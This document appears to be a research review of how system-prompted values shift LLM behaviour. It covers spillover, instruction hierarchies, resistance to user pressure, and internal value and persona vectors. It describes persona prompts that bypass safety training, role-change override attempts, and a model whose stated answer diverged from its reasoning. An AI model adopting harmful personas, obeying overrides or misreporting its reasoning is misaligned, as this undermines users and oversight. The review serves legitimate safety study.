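One could argue that a good simulator should make these shifts. If risk-seeking people really do prefer brighter phone cases, then a model told only that someone likes risk should lean towards the tangerine one, and would simulate that person less well if it didn't.

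Ren and colleagues accept this where the prompt leaves the colour preference unstated. One of their experiments suggests that the models treat the persona as evidence. After the models saw 16 examples of people whose preferences on the two matters went together, the persona strongly affected the unrelated choice. When the examples showed the opposite pattern, the average effect reversed in all five models, though Gemma-2's reversal was small enough to be due to chance. A sensible guesser would also change its guesses after seeing such examples.

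But an inference is good only if the association is real and the model gets its size about right. In Ren's unstated condition, average sensitivity on colour and sound questions ranged from 0.60 to 0.78. If half of all people were risk-seeking, and their choices mirrored those of the cautious half, a gap of 0.70 would mean a correlation of 0.70 between attitude to risk and taste. That would be extraordinarily high, even though the prompts described people at opposite extremes. Ren's team collected no human data, so they can't say what the true figure is, but the model may be exaggerating it. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites earlier research that found simulations overstate a group's stereotypical traits and understate the variety within it.

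The associations may not match human ones in direction either. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate how the 24 traits correlate in people. These estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the measured spillover. The comparison used models that were trained rather than prompted, so it is indirect evidence about prompts.

The reply fails once the prompt declares that the user has no colour preference. Knowing that someone likes risk might help us guess their taste in colours, but it adds nothing if we already know that they have none:

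P(tangerine, given risk-seeking and indifferent) = P(tangerine, given cautious and indifferent)

Tie-breaking could explain the choice of phone case, since a person who is indifferent to colour still has to pick one and a risk-seeker may favour the brighter one. It doesn't explain the choice of fund, because the user's attitude to risk already gives a reason to choose one. A cautious person who doesn't care about colour should want the stable fund whether its brochure is orange or grey.

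Whether the reply applies also depends on what the prompt is for. A researcher who wants to simulate a person may welcome realistic associations. The developer of the budget assistant didn't ask for guesses about a security-loving person's other tastes, such as fonts, and has no use for them even if they are correct. Changes that the Schwartz circle predicts, such as less interest in excitement, don't count as spillover because they are part of the value.

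### Wide spillover and weak transfer

The same persona prompt can change a model's taste in phone cases and barely change the behaviour it was supposed to change, as happened with personas in other experiments. Under the formula for the phone cases, a push of 1.5 in either direction changes the choice dramatically when nothing else favours either option, but hardly at all when the task strongly favours one. This may explain the difference, since two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip leave almost nothing else to consider, while a card game with a stated goal of winning points leaves much less room for a persona to affect the choice.

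The budget assistant could have both problems. The security prompt might leave its advice about a bonus unchanged but make it always pick the plainer of two equally good spreadsheet templates. A developer who checked only one of these choices would conclude that the prompt was powerful if it was the template, or that it did nothing if it was the bonus.

Spillover can occur even when transfer is strong. In Ren's experiments, the personas also strongly affected decisions about risk, probably because those questions offered a plain choice between a variable option and a stable one with the same expected value.

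Telling the model when a preference applies may help with both problems. In a further test, Ren's team stated the user's preferences on both matters and named the one that should decide each question. Sensitivity fell to 0.003 or less on all five models, while the intended effect stayed between 0.79 and 0.94. The test doesn't show that such a rule would close the neutrality gap, because the prompt stated a direction for both preferences. The rule also requires the developer to know in advance which value should decide each question.

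## Does the shift hold under pressure and conflicting instructions?

A value prompt can conflict with a user's instruction, with a user's arguments against the stance it produces, or with a value favoured by the model's training. The strongest recent models usually follow the system prompt when a user's instruction contradicts it. Their resistance to argument varies much more, and few experiments have tested a prompted value against a trained one. Most of the evidence comes from formatting rules, factual questions and judgments about texts, so it applies only indirectly to prompted values.

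### How models learn to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, argued that models often treated a developer's instructions and a stranger's text as equally important. It proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools, such as web pages.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. A car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish if a user asks, because that is compatible with selling cars, but it should not obey a user who tells it that it is now a gardening helper.

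Wallace's team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed. The trained model resisted many more attacks, including kinds not in its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

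Value prompts fit this scheme awkwardly because "you greatly value security" doesn't forbid anything. If a user asks the household-budget assistant for help investing a bonus in a friend's restaurant, the assistant could help, help with a warning, or try to talk the user out of it, and the ranking doesn't determine which response is right.

Tests of the ranking mostly avoid this problem by using instructions that are easy to check. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu et al., 2025) counted an instruction to respond only in English as a testable rule, but not an instruction to respond humorously. A bare value prompt would not count either, so we should expect value prompts to be less predictable in a conflict than the rules in these tests.

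### Does the ranking hold?

Older models often ignored the ranking. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing tasks with contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75 to 91 percent of the time when there was no conflict. In a conflict, they followed the system prompt in only 10 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the model. (The rest includes replies that satisfied neither instruction.)

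The failures followed a pattern. All six models tended to use lowercase rather than capitals and to write more than ten sentences, whichever instruction had priority. Some responses that appeared to put the user's instruction first therefore reflected the model's training instead.

Geng's team also labelled the instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the models which to follow. With this guidance in the system prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's compliance rose from 14 to 76 percent. So the model could follow a stated order of priority, but placing an instruction in the system prompt wasn't enough to give it priority.

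Newer models do much better on a broader test. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer. When a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, the models followed the rule 84.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1 and Qwen3-235B 60.4. These figures aren't directly comparable with Geng's, partly because a model could often pass by refusing the user's request.

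The rules closest to values restricted a model's topics or attitude, and models followed them 93.8 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but one of the rules banned disparagement, which a model trained to be polite would probably avoid anyway. An instruction to be scornful would be a harder test.

McCauley and colleagues tested 99 cases with and without strengthening clauses, such as an instruction to ignore override attempts. The clauses raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 percent. Every case had only one user message, however, so the benchmark can't show whether models would keep following a rule after repeated objections.

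A value prompt may also have to compete with the rest of the system prompt. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained 5.1 testable rules on average. When they added as many as 20 rules to the prompt for an adventure game, the success of every model they tested fell towards zero, even though no user opposed the rules.

### Is it the system prompt or its position?

Unlike a user message, a system prompt comes first, has a special role marker, and often reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these features by sending the same sentence in different ways to 14 open-weight models. The sentences were instructions such as which tool to call or where to save a file.

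When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time. That fell to 23 to 63 percent when the instructions were in separate messages. A system prompt is a separate message that comes before the user's, so its position is a disadvantage on many of these models.

In most conflicts between an instruction at the start of the system message and a later message, every Qwen model followed the later message. In tasks involving tools and files, all 14 models followed an instruction over a conflicting one less often when it was in the system message than when the same text was sent first in a user message under a label such as "Operator policy". The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. However, OpenAI's two open-weight models followed the developer's message in most conflicts over actions, which their training was meant to achieve.

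*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar split among eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the type of message made no difference. A developer therefore can't assume that a value prompt has special authority without testing the model.

Checking by hand whether a shift holds would be tedious, and automatic checks are biased. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models comparing two replies often prefer the one that obeys the user and violates the system prompt. A developer who relied on such a judge could choose replies that abandoned the prompted value. Replies also rarely reveal a conflict. When Laddha and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9 percent of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

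### What happens when the user argues?

The ranking of instructions applies when a user orders the assistant to forget about security, but not when a user argues that caution is cowardice. Persuasion studies test how models respond to arguments, mostly using questions that have correct answers.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. If a model answered correctly, a simulated user spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer. The user might appeal to evidence, authority or emotion, or repeat the wrong answer. After each turn, the researchers asked the question again without adding this test to the conversation.

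GPT-4o abandoned 51 percent of its correct answers to the knowledge questions, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97 percent. Among the seven open-weight models, plain repetition worked at least as well as any of the more elaborate arguments.

These models are now old. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found more resistance in newer ones. They tested nine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with eight rounds of challenges, including "Are you sure?", an insult, and a claim that most people disagreed. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o on a score that penalises early mistakes most heavily (d = 0.12 to 0.40), but only seven were on a simple average over the rounds. GPT-5.1 was correct 98.9 percent of the time under challenge, while Claude 4.5, at 86.3 percent, did worse than GPT-4o.

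GPT-4o scored 91.3 percent here but lost half its correct answers in Tan's experiment. The most likely explanation is that this test used weaker pressure and easier questions. Only two of the eight challenges named a wrong answer, and none included an argument for it. GPT-4o also got 78 percent of these questions right at the start, compared with 56 percent of Tan's. A model's resistance to persuasion on one test therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

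Comparing new reasoning models with one older model can't show that reasoning made the difference. The same researchers ran a better comparison in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), where they switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-32B. Under eight rounds of pressure, the model abandoned correct answers at a rate of 12 percent with reasoning on and 30 percent with it off.

In about half the cases where the reasoning model first gave in, its written reasoning had still reached the correct answer. When asked where tonsil tissue is found and then "Are you sure?", it worked out the right option again but answered with a different one. If something similar happens with values, the budget assistant could conclude in its reasoning that saving is best and then tell an insistent user to spend. A test that looked only at the reply would miss that the prompted value had still shaped the reasoning.

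### Pressure that adapts

Real users can change tactics when an argument fails. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on judgments such as whether a text was toxic, whether an AI had written it, or how much a political answer hedged. Such judgments are closer to values than answers to trivia questions, since the model has to apply a standard to an unclear case.

Under fixed pressure, the user repeated the same kind of challenge for ten turns. Mild doubt, a counterargument or an appeal to expertise overturned about a fifth of the verdicts, with few more overturned after the second turn. A false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed was the most effective opening challenge, overturning about 27 percent immediately. Under adaptive pressure, another model read the conversation and wrote each new challenge to suit it. At first this was no more effective than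 mild doubt, but it continued to overturn verdicts, and by the tenth turn the models had abandoned about half of their original ones.

The researchers chose borderline cases, which made the models look less stable. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, fixed pressure changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts than it did on the borderline cases, but adaptive pressure worked about as well on both. The models changed only 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question or altered it trivially, so random variation can't explain the results.

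The three models that ran with reasoning kept the most verdicts. Two of them were Gemini models that ran only with reasoning. The third, Grok 4.1, ran both ways and kept 81 percent of its verdicts with reasoning and 65 percent without, averaged over all types of pressure. This supports the result from Qwen3.

Across every task and type of pressure, the verdicts that changed most were those on which the nine models had initially disagreed. If prompted values behave similarly, a prompt to value security should hold up well when a user proposes gambling the rent money. It should hold up less well in close cases, such as a choice between two reasonable mortgages, which are also where a value prompt is most useful.

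### From facts to prompted values

A prompted value could be harder to dislodge than a factual answer because the instruction stays in the context window, where the model can refer back to it after every objection. It could also be easier to dislodge, because a model can work out a factual answer again when challenged, but no calculation shows how much a person should value security.

One of Tan's experiments comes fairly close to testing a prompted trait under pressure. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to be "a cautious and critical AI assistant" that accepts correct information and isn't swayed by dubious claims. The share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 94 to 81 percent on safety questions, but only from 97 to 95 percent on knowledge questions. This result comes from one small, old model, but it suggests that telling a model to be firm doesn't necessarily make it firm.

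A direct test would need to apply the same objection to a model without the value prompt. The share of the shift that survives is

share kept = (P₁ − U₁) / (P₀ − U₀)

where P is the prompted model's score, U is the unprompted model's score, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the objection. Suppose the prompted budget assistant recommends saving $2,500 of a bonus and the unprompted one recommends $1,500. After the user calls caution cowardly, they recommend $1,700 and $1,100. The prompted assistant's advice has dropped by $800, but $400 of that would have happened anyway, and 60 percent of the shift remains.

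### Do prompts that oppose training give way sooner?

Prompt-induced value shifts probably hold under pressure and conflicting instructions. Most of the evidence for this comes from agents and personas, although personas tend to fade back towards the default over a long conversation even when nobody argues with them.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave each agent a goal in its system prompt and then exposed it to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent.

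*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) is more directly relevant to training. The three models tested, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were more likely to violate a constraint in the system prompt if it went against values they already held strongly, such as privacy and computer security. Violations were also more common under pressure from the environment and in longer contexts. The constraints were instructions for writing code, so they were more specific than a typical value prompt.

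Tan's results fit the same pattern, but less clearly. On average, models abandoned 52 percent of their correct answers to safety questions and 79 percent of those to knowledge questions. Safety training may have made the models less likely to abandon their safety answers. But they may simply have found the safety questions easier, since they initially answered 70 percent of them correctly, compared with 39 percent of the knowledge questions.

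A system prompt can partly counteract training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes odd habits that post-training leaves in models. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude made these habits much rarer but didn't eliminate them. A one-sentence value prompt might achieve less, because those prompts are long and detailed and targeted habits rather than values.

A prompt can still override a trained preference at first. Zhang's team, for example, made hedonism GPT-5.2's top-ranked value with a single prompt. But the evidence suggests that such a shift needs more support to last. As in tests of drift, the prompted value should be one the default persona doesn't already favour. Otherwise P₀ − U₀ in the formula above would be close to zero, and the share kept would be meaningless.

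Prompts also shouldn't always override a model's trained values, because people sometimes assign a model a persona to get around its safety training. A model that always adopted the prompted values would have no defence against this.

### When should a model give way?

Persuasion studies are more useful when they include users who are right. In a test that measures only resistance, a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly, even though it would be a bad adviser.

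Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models a rival answer, with supporting reasoning, to a question they had already answered. The models switched 66 percent of the time if their first answer was wrong and 45 percent if it was right, so they could distinguish good objections from bad ones to some degree. But seven of the eight chose the rival answer more often when a user presented it as an objection than when they compared the two answers side by side. The user's role in the conversation therefore influenced the models' choices, apart from the quality of the argument.

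The bluntest objection, which only stated what the answer "should be", succeeded 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for the full argument. This doesn't establish that confidence persuades models better than reasons do. "The answer should be C" sounds like an instruction, and some of the models may have obeyed it without being persuaded.

The share of changes that are for the worse can also be misleading. In *Jagged Judges*, 56 to 63 percent of the changes under fixed pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70 percent under adaptive pressure. Pressure therefore made the judgments less accurate overall, but this doesn't show that models were worse at resisting bad objections than good ones. A judge that is initially right 70 percent of the time and then reverses verdicts at random will also make 70 percent of its changes for the worse.

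Tan's team avoided this problem by measuring the two kinds of change separately. They also trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one only to resist misleading arguments and the other to accept valid corrections as well. The table shows the results for safety questions.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected after valid arguments | Right answers abandoned after misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 12% |
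| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to be cautious | 87% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained only to resist | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to do both | 70% | 14% |

The model trained only to resist persuasion also resisted valid arguments, yet a test with only misleading arguments would have ranked it first. The model trained both to resist misleading arguments and to accept valid ones was far better at distinguishing between them. GPT-4o's resistance on safety also partly reflected a general tendency to keep its answers, since it kept about three quarters of its wrong ones.

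A model can change its advice without retreating from a prompted value. Suppose the budget assistant recommends putting a $3,000 bonus into savings, and the user replies that they owe $3,000 on a credit card at 24 percent interest. The debt costs about $720 a year, while savings at 4 percent would earn $120. An assistant that greatly values security should now recommend paying off most or all of the debt, because that makes the user more secure. The same change would be a failure if the assistant made it after being called a coward.

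The harder case is a user who understands the risk and wants to take it. It is their money, and a good adviser would normally state the concern once and then help. But a developer may have legal or practical reasons for a firmer line, and the model can't infer these from "you greatly value security". The developer could add a sentence such as:

*The user decides how much risk to take. If a plan would leave them with less than a month of expenses, say so clearly before helping with it.*

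With this addition, the assistant would yield more often, but it would do so where the developer intended. Researchers could then count yielding anywhere else as a failure of the prompt.

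## How far does the shift reach into the model's internal representations?

In one study, value prompts seemed to work through many of the same internal mechanisms as a model's trained values, along with something closer to a general tendency to obey. Experiments on personas and preferences give conflicting results about what else changes inside the model.

Every prompt changes a model's activations, so a trace of a value prompt in them is not enough to show that the value shift is deep. A classifier trained to detect value prompts from activations would almost certainly succeed, but this would show only that the model had processed the prompt. It is more useful to ask whether the activations resemble those of a model expressing the value unprompted.

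### Building a value vector

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, by Han and colleagues (not the team behind *The Personality Illusion*), addresses this question directly, using 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, all relevant to Schwartz values. Models answered the messages both with an empty system prompt and with a prompt to prioritise a value.

GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5 percent of the time. For example, an answer that recommended certifications and promotions to raise one's salary expressed achievement, while one that recommended guilt-free rest to separate self-worth from productivity did not.

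A model computes its activations in a series of layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, each token has a list of 3,584 numbers at every layer. The team averaged these lists over each answer and calculated

value vector = mean activations when the value is expressed − mean activations when it is not

Each value has a trained vector, taken from answers without a value prompt, and a prompted vector, taken from answers with one. Both sides of the prompted comparison include the prompt, so the effect of its mere presence should largely cancel out.

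Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the trained vector were (1, 0), and the prompted vector were (0.6, 0.8). Both have a length of 1, so

cosine = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

To find what the trained vector contains that the prompted one lacks, we subtract the part that lies along the prompted direction:

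(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

If the prompted vector and another vector have a cosine of 0.6, they overlap considerably, yet each keeps 80 percent of its length after its component along the other is removed. The remainder is at right angles to the other vector.

In the real models, the two vectors for the same value partly overlapped. Removing the trained direction shortened the prompted vectors by 32 to 73 percent, compared with 20 percent in the example.

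### Does adding the vector change the answers?

Overlap between vectors doesn't show that they affect behaviour. Han and colleagues tested for such an effect with activation steering, adding a multiple of a vector to the activations at every token. They used the largest multiple that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than 5 points. The table shows how much steering raised the target value's score in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten values and five languages.

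| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Trained, without the prompted direction | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the trained direction | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The team extracted both full vectors from English, but the vectors also made the model express the value in other languages. The researchers emphasise that the prompted vector still works without the trained direction. On the questionnaire, it kept 73 percent of its effect, while the trained vector kept only 27 percent without the prompted direction. But in free-form answers, both kept about half. The prompted vector's apparent independence may therefore depend heavily on how models fill in rating scales.

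The study covered seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all four models that the team added as a check, the prompted vector had the larger average effect, though the gap ranged from 0.08 points in Qwen3-14B to 0.91 in Gemma 2 9B. Steering raised the questionnaire scores of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in English but usually lowered them in other languages.

The vectors also affected choices outside the values questionnaire. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games used to measure unethical behaviour, the prompted power vector increased power-seeking by 11.3 percent and the trained one by 6.6 percent. Both benevolence vectors reduced it by about 3 percent. This is evidence that the vectors represent more than the wording of questionnaire items, although steering with a vector differs from prompting the model.

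### What do trained and prompted values share?

For each value, Han's team calculated the direction that the trained and prompted vectors had most in common. When they plotted all ten shared directions in two dimensions, related values appeared near each other, and the four wider groups formed roughly the arrangement that Schwartz's theory predicts. The directions that separated trained from prompted vectors did not form this pattern. The model therefore seems to represent the relationships between values in the shared directions.

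This makes it less likely that a value prompt works only by making the model repeat certain words. But using a concept doesn't require being committed to it. A monk and a novelist writing about a monk both need the concept of tradition, so detecting the concept in both of their brains wouldn't show which of them is committed to tradition.

The team also looked at individual neurons, the units whose outputs add up to the activations. Amplifying neurons aligned with the shared direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by 1.44 points. Amplifying those specific to prompted values raised them by 0.86, and those specific to trained values by 0.39. However, only 5 to 9 percent of the neurons, depending on how strictly the team selected them, had automatic descriptions with a recognisable connection to values, so most evidently do other things too.

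### What is different about a prompted value?

Trained values produce more varied language than prompted ones. When the team steered with only the part unique to trained values, 40 percent of the two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20 percent for the part unique to prompted values. With the full vectors, the gap narrowed to 36 versus 34 percent. For the value of achievement, the trained vector often produced words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted vector produced "achievement" and "goals".

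The prompt may simply supply those words. To check, the researchers wrote prompts that described how an ambitious person behaves without naming the value. Answers became more varied, but the prompted vectors favoured only a slightly wider range of words. Vectors from these prompts scored 0.159 for range (higher is wider), compared with 0.141 for those from ordinary value prompts and 0.313 for trained vectors. Copying from the prompt is therefore only part of the explanation.

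The prompted vectors also shared a component that wasn't specific to any value. Subtracting each trained vector from its prompted counterpart gave ten differences that pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Adding the average difference made models follow instructions more readily, including in tasks unrelated to values and when their training would normally lead them to refuse.

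That fits the idea that a prompted value is partly obedience, but the method makes such a result likely. When a prompt tells the model to express a value, the answers that express it are usually the ones in which the model followed the instruction. The prompted vector comes from comparing those answers with the rest, so it should contain a direction for obedience even if following the prompt also changes the model's priorities. The experiment shows that obedience is part of a prompted value, but not that it is the only part.

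### Opposite instructions and persona vectors

Comparing two opposite instructions reduces this problem, because the model follows an instruction in both cases. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to find directions for traits such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the procedure to base models. For each trait, it uses five pairs of opposite descriptions, 20 questions to extract the vector and another 20 to test it. One pair describes a character called Alex as either intent on causing harm or guided by a strong ethical compass. A judge model scores how strongly the answers express the trait.

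According to Lu and colleagues, Chen's team showed that persona vectors, which are derived from prompts, can also detect changes in character caused by finetuning. The vectors and these changes must therefore share some internal structure. This independently supports the overlap reported in *Dual Mechanisms*, though for traits rather than Schwartz values.

Han and colleagues compared their vectors with Chen's vector for altruism. The cosine similarity was 0.42 for prompted benevolence and 0.31 for trained benevolence, which makes sense because benevolence and altruism are closely related. The trained power vector had a similarity of only 0.03, but the prompted one had 0.23, even though power has no obvious connection to altruism. One explanation is that the prompted power vector and Chen's vector both contain a trace of prompting itself, which would mean that using opposite instructions doesn't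 remove it completely.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues studied whole characters. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from editor to leviathan. They used five system prompts for each role and asked every role the same 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. They discarded answers that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations from the rest into one or two vectors per role.

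They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The roles varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. Their order along it was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default persona was very close to the professional end of this direction, but far from either end of the other main directions.

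The team then defined the Assistant Axis as the default persona's average activations minus the average of the role-playing vectors. This axis points in much the same direction as the main component.

The axis seems to predate the default persona. When the researchers added it to base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the completions more often described supportive professions, including therapist and consultant. Post-training apparently built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model could already represent.

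An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant along the axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers, so distance doesn't measure how good a model's values are. A power prompt and a generosity prompt could likewise move a model by the same distance while changing its priorities in opposite ways. The experiment didn't place Schwartz value prompts on the axis, so it doesn't show how far either prompt would move a model.

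### Which conversations move the model?

Lu's team tested whether models leave the default persona without being told to. They gave the models no system prompt and ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with simulated users and up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the default persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

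Messages that asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the models in place on the axis. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them. The position of a reply depended mostly on the user's latest message. A statistical model given only that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

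The coding result may not extend to the much longer agentic sessions in which Ding and colleagues found changes in style. The two studies may also have measured different things, because Ding and colleagues had no access to activations.

### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the default by setting a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activations, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the minimum, then

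new activations = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

The term h · v is the model's current position along v. If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2v, which brings it up to 5. If the model is at 7, the formula changes nothing. Ordinary steering would shift it in both cases.

The team tested capping on prompts that assign a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without meaningfully lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. In one simulated conversation, the uncapped Qwen model encouraged a distressed user's isolation, while the capped one suggested connecting with other people.

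The researchers tried many combinations of layers and minimum positions and reported the best one, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts. A cap could also weaken a legitimate value prompt that pulled the model far enough from its default. It would probably have little effect on the household-budget assistant, since caution is fairly typical of an assistant, but it might weaken a character devoted to hedonism.

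### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the default persona. Both the success of prompts that assign harmful characters and the model's drift in therapy and philosophy conversations, where nobody told it to become someone else, support this.

The shift in activations can also reverse during a conversation. In one case, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, but its activations returned to the default range after several ordinary requests for explanations. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

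The default identity can also survive a role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. It claimed to have been born in São Paulo only after the researchers steered it away from the assistant identity. The models' default identity was therefore easy to displace in some contexts but surprisingly hard in others.

"Loosely" also implies a comparison with more firmly attached models, but the study included none. Its evidence justifies the practical conclusion that developers can't rely on the default persona to persist, but doesn't show how much more firmly these models could be attached to it.

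### Does playing a role change what the model treats as true?

A model playing Aristotle may say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) tested whether playing such a role also changes the model's internal representation of truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters and trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then compared falsehoods each character would have believed with falsehoods the character would have rejected on the same topics. For Darwin, the believed falsehoods included the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

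With only a system prompt, Llama gave its character's name, birthplace and other details correctly in every test, but its representation of truth barely changed. The role had some selective effect, since the probe scored falsehoods the character believed as slightly less false than other falsehoods, though still not within the range of true statements.

Finetuning provides a comparison for the size of prompt-induced shifts. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training Llama on in-character answers raised the believed falsehoods by 0.05. Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains a character from a written description of its outlook, raised them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, produced the largest change, raising falsehoods that denied or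 endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28.

The models' behaviour differed in a similar way. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the model trained on in-character answers maintained its character's false beliefs 14 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent after Open Character Training. Prompting alone led to even less commitment than training on in-character answers. The model often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character.

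Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect how plausible a statement is rather than what the model believes. They also placed the statements in the user's message, though moving them to the model's own message didn't significantly change the results.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report much larger changes. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and looked for a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. For each question, they calculated

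margin = score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer

and added up the results. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the margin is 3. A negative margin means that the model now represents the wrong answer as the more factual one.

A game in which the model had to give opposite answers reversed the margin. The direction might therefore have represented the expected answer instead of the true one, so the researchers fitted a new direction that still worked during the game. They then gave the model existing conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In another, a model praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin reversed for questions about these subjects but stayed roughly the same for questions about basic science.

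When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. Fictional stories about similar subjects had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a lasting change of belief. The switching supports their view, since a lasting belief would be unlikely to reverse with every speaker.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Sturgeon used prompts that assigned the model an identity, while Lampinen used conversations in which the model had already argued for the claims being tested. Lampinen's team also measured differently, reading the activations at the model's own yes-or-no answer. Arguing for a claim over a few pages may change how the model represents it more than being told to be someone who believes it.

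### Does a prompt change what the model prefers?

Evidence about preferences is more relevant than evidence about facts, because values concern what is worth choosing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They converted the choices into a score for each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. The models had no persona prompt at this stage, so the resulting preference vector came from the default persona.

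The team then added prompts such as "you adore cheese". These changed which tasks the models chose, and the probe's readings changed along with the choices (the correlation was about 0.95 on tasks related to the prompt). A direction learned from trained preferences could therefore track preferences that came from a prompt.

In one test, the researchers showed Gemma harmful and harmless tasks on the same topics, each with a reply that carried out the request. On average, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the default persona, but 1.15 points higher under an evil persona.

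A probe trained on a separate model, which read the same conversations but had no persona, did not show this reversal. The probe's gap still shrank from −3.23 to −1.01, so the wording of the conversations could explain some of the change.

Steering provided causal evidence that the vector affects the model's choices. Adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other could move Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 1 percent to 99 percent. Under six other personas, the same vector could move that chance from about 5 to 95 percent on average.

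The vector could represent what the model is expected to choose under the prompt instead of what it prefers. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its persona. This doesn't settle the question, because a vector that only represented "pick this one" would have the same effect.

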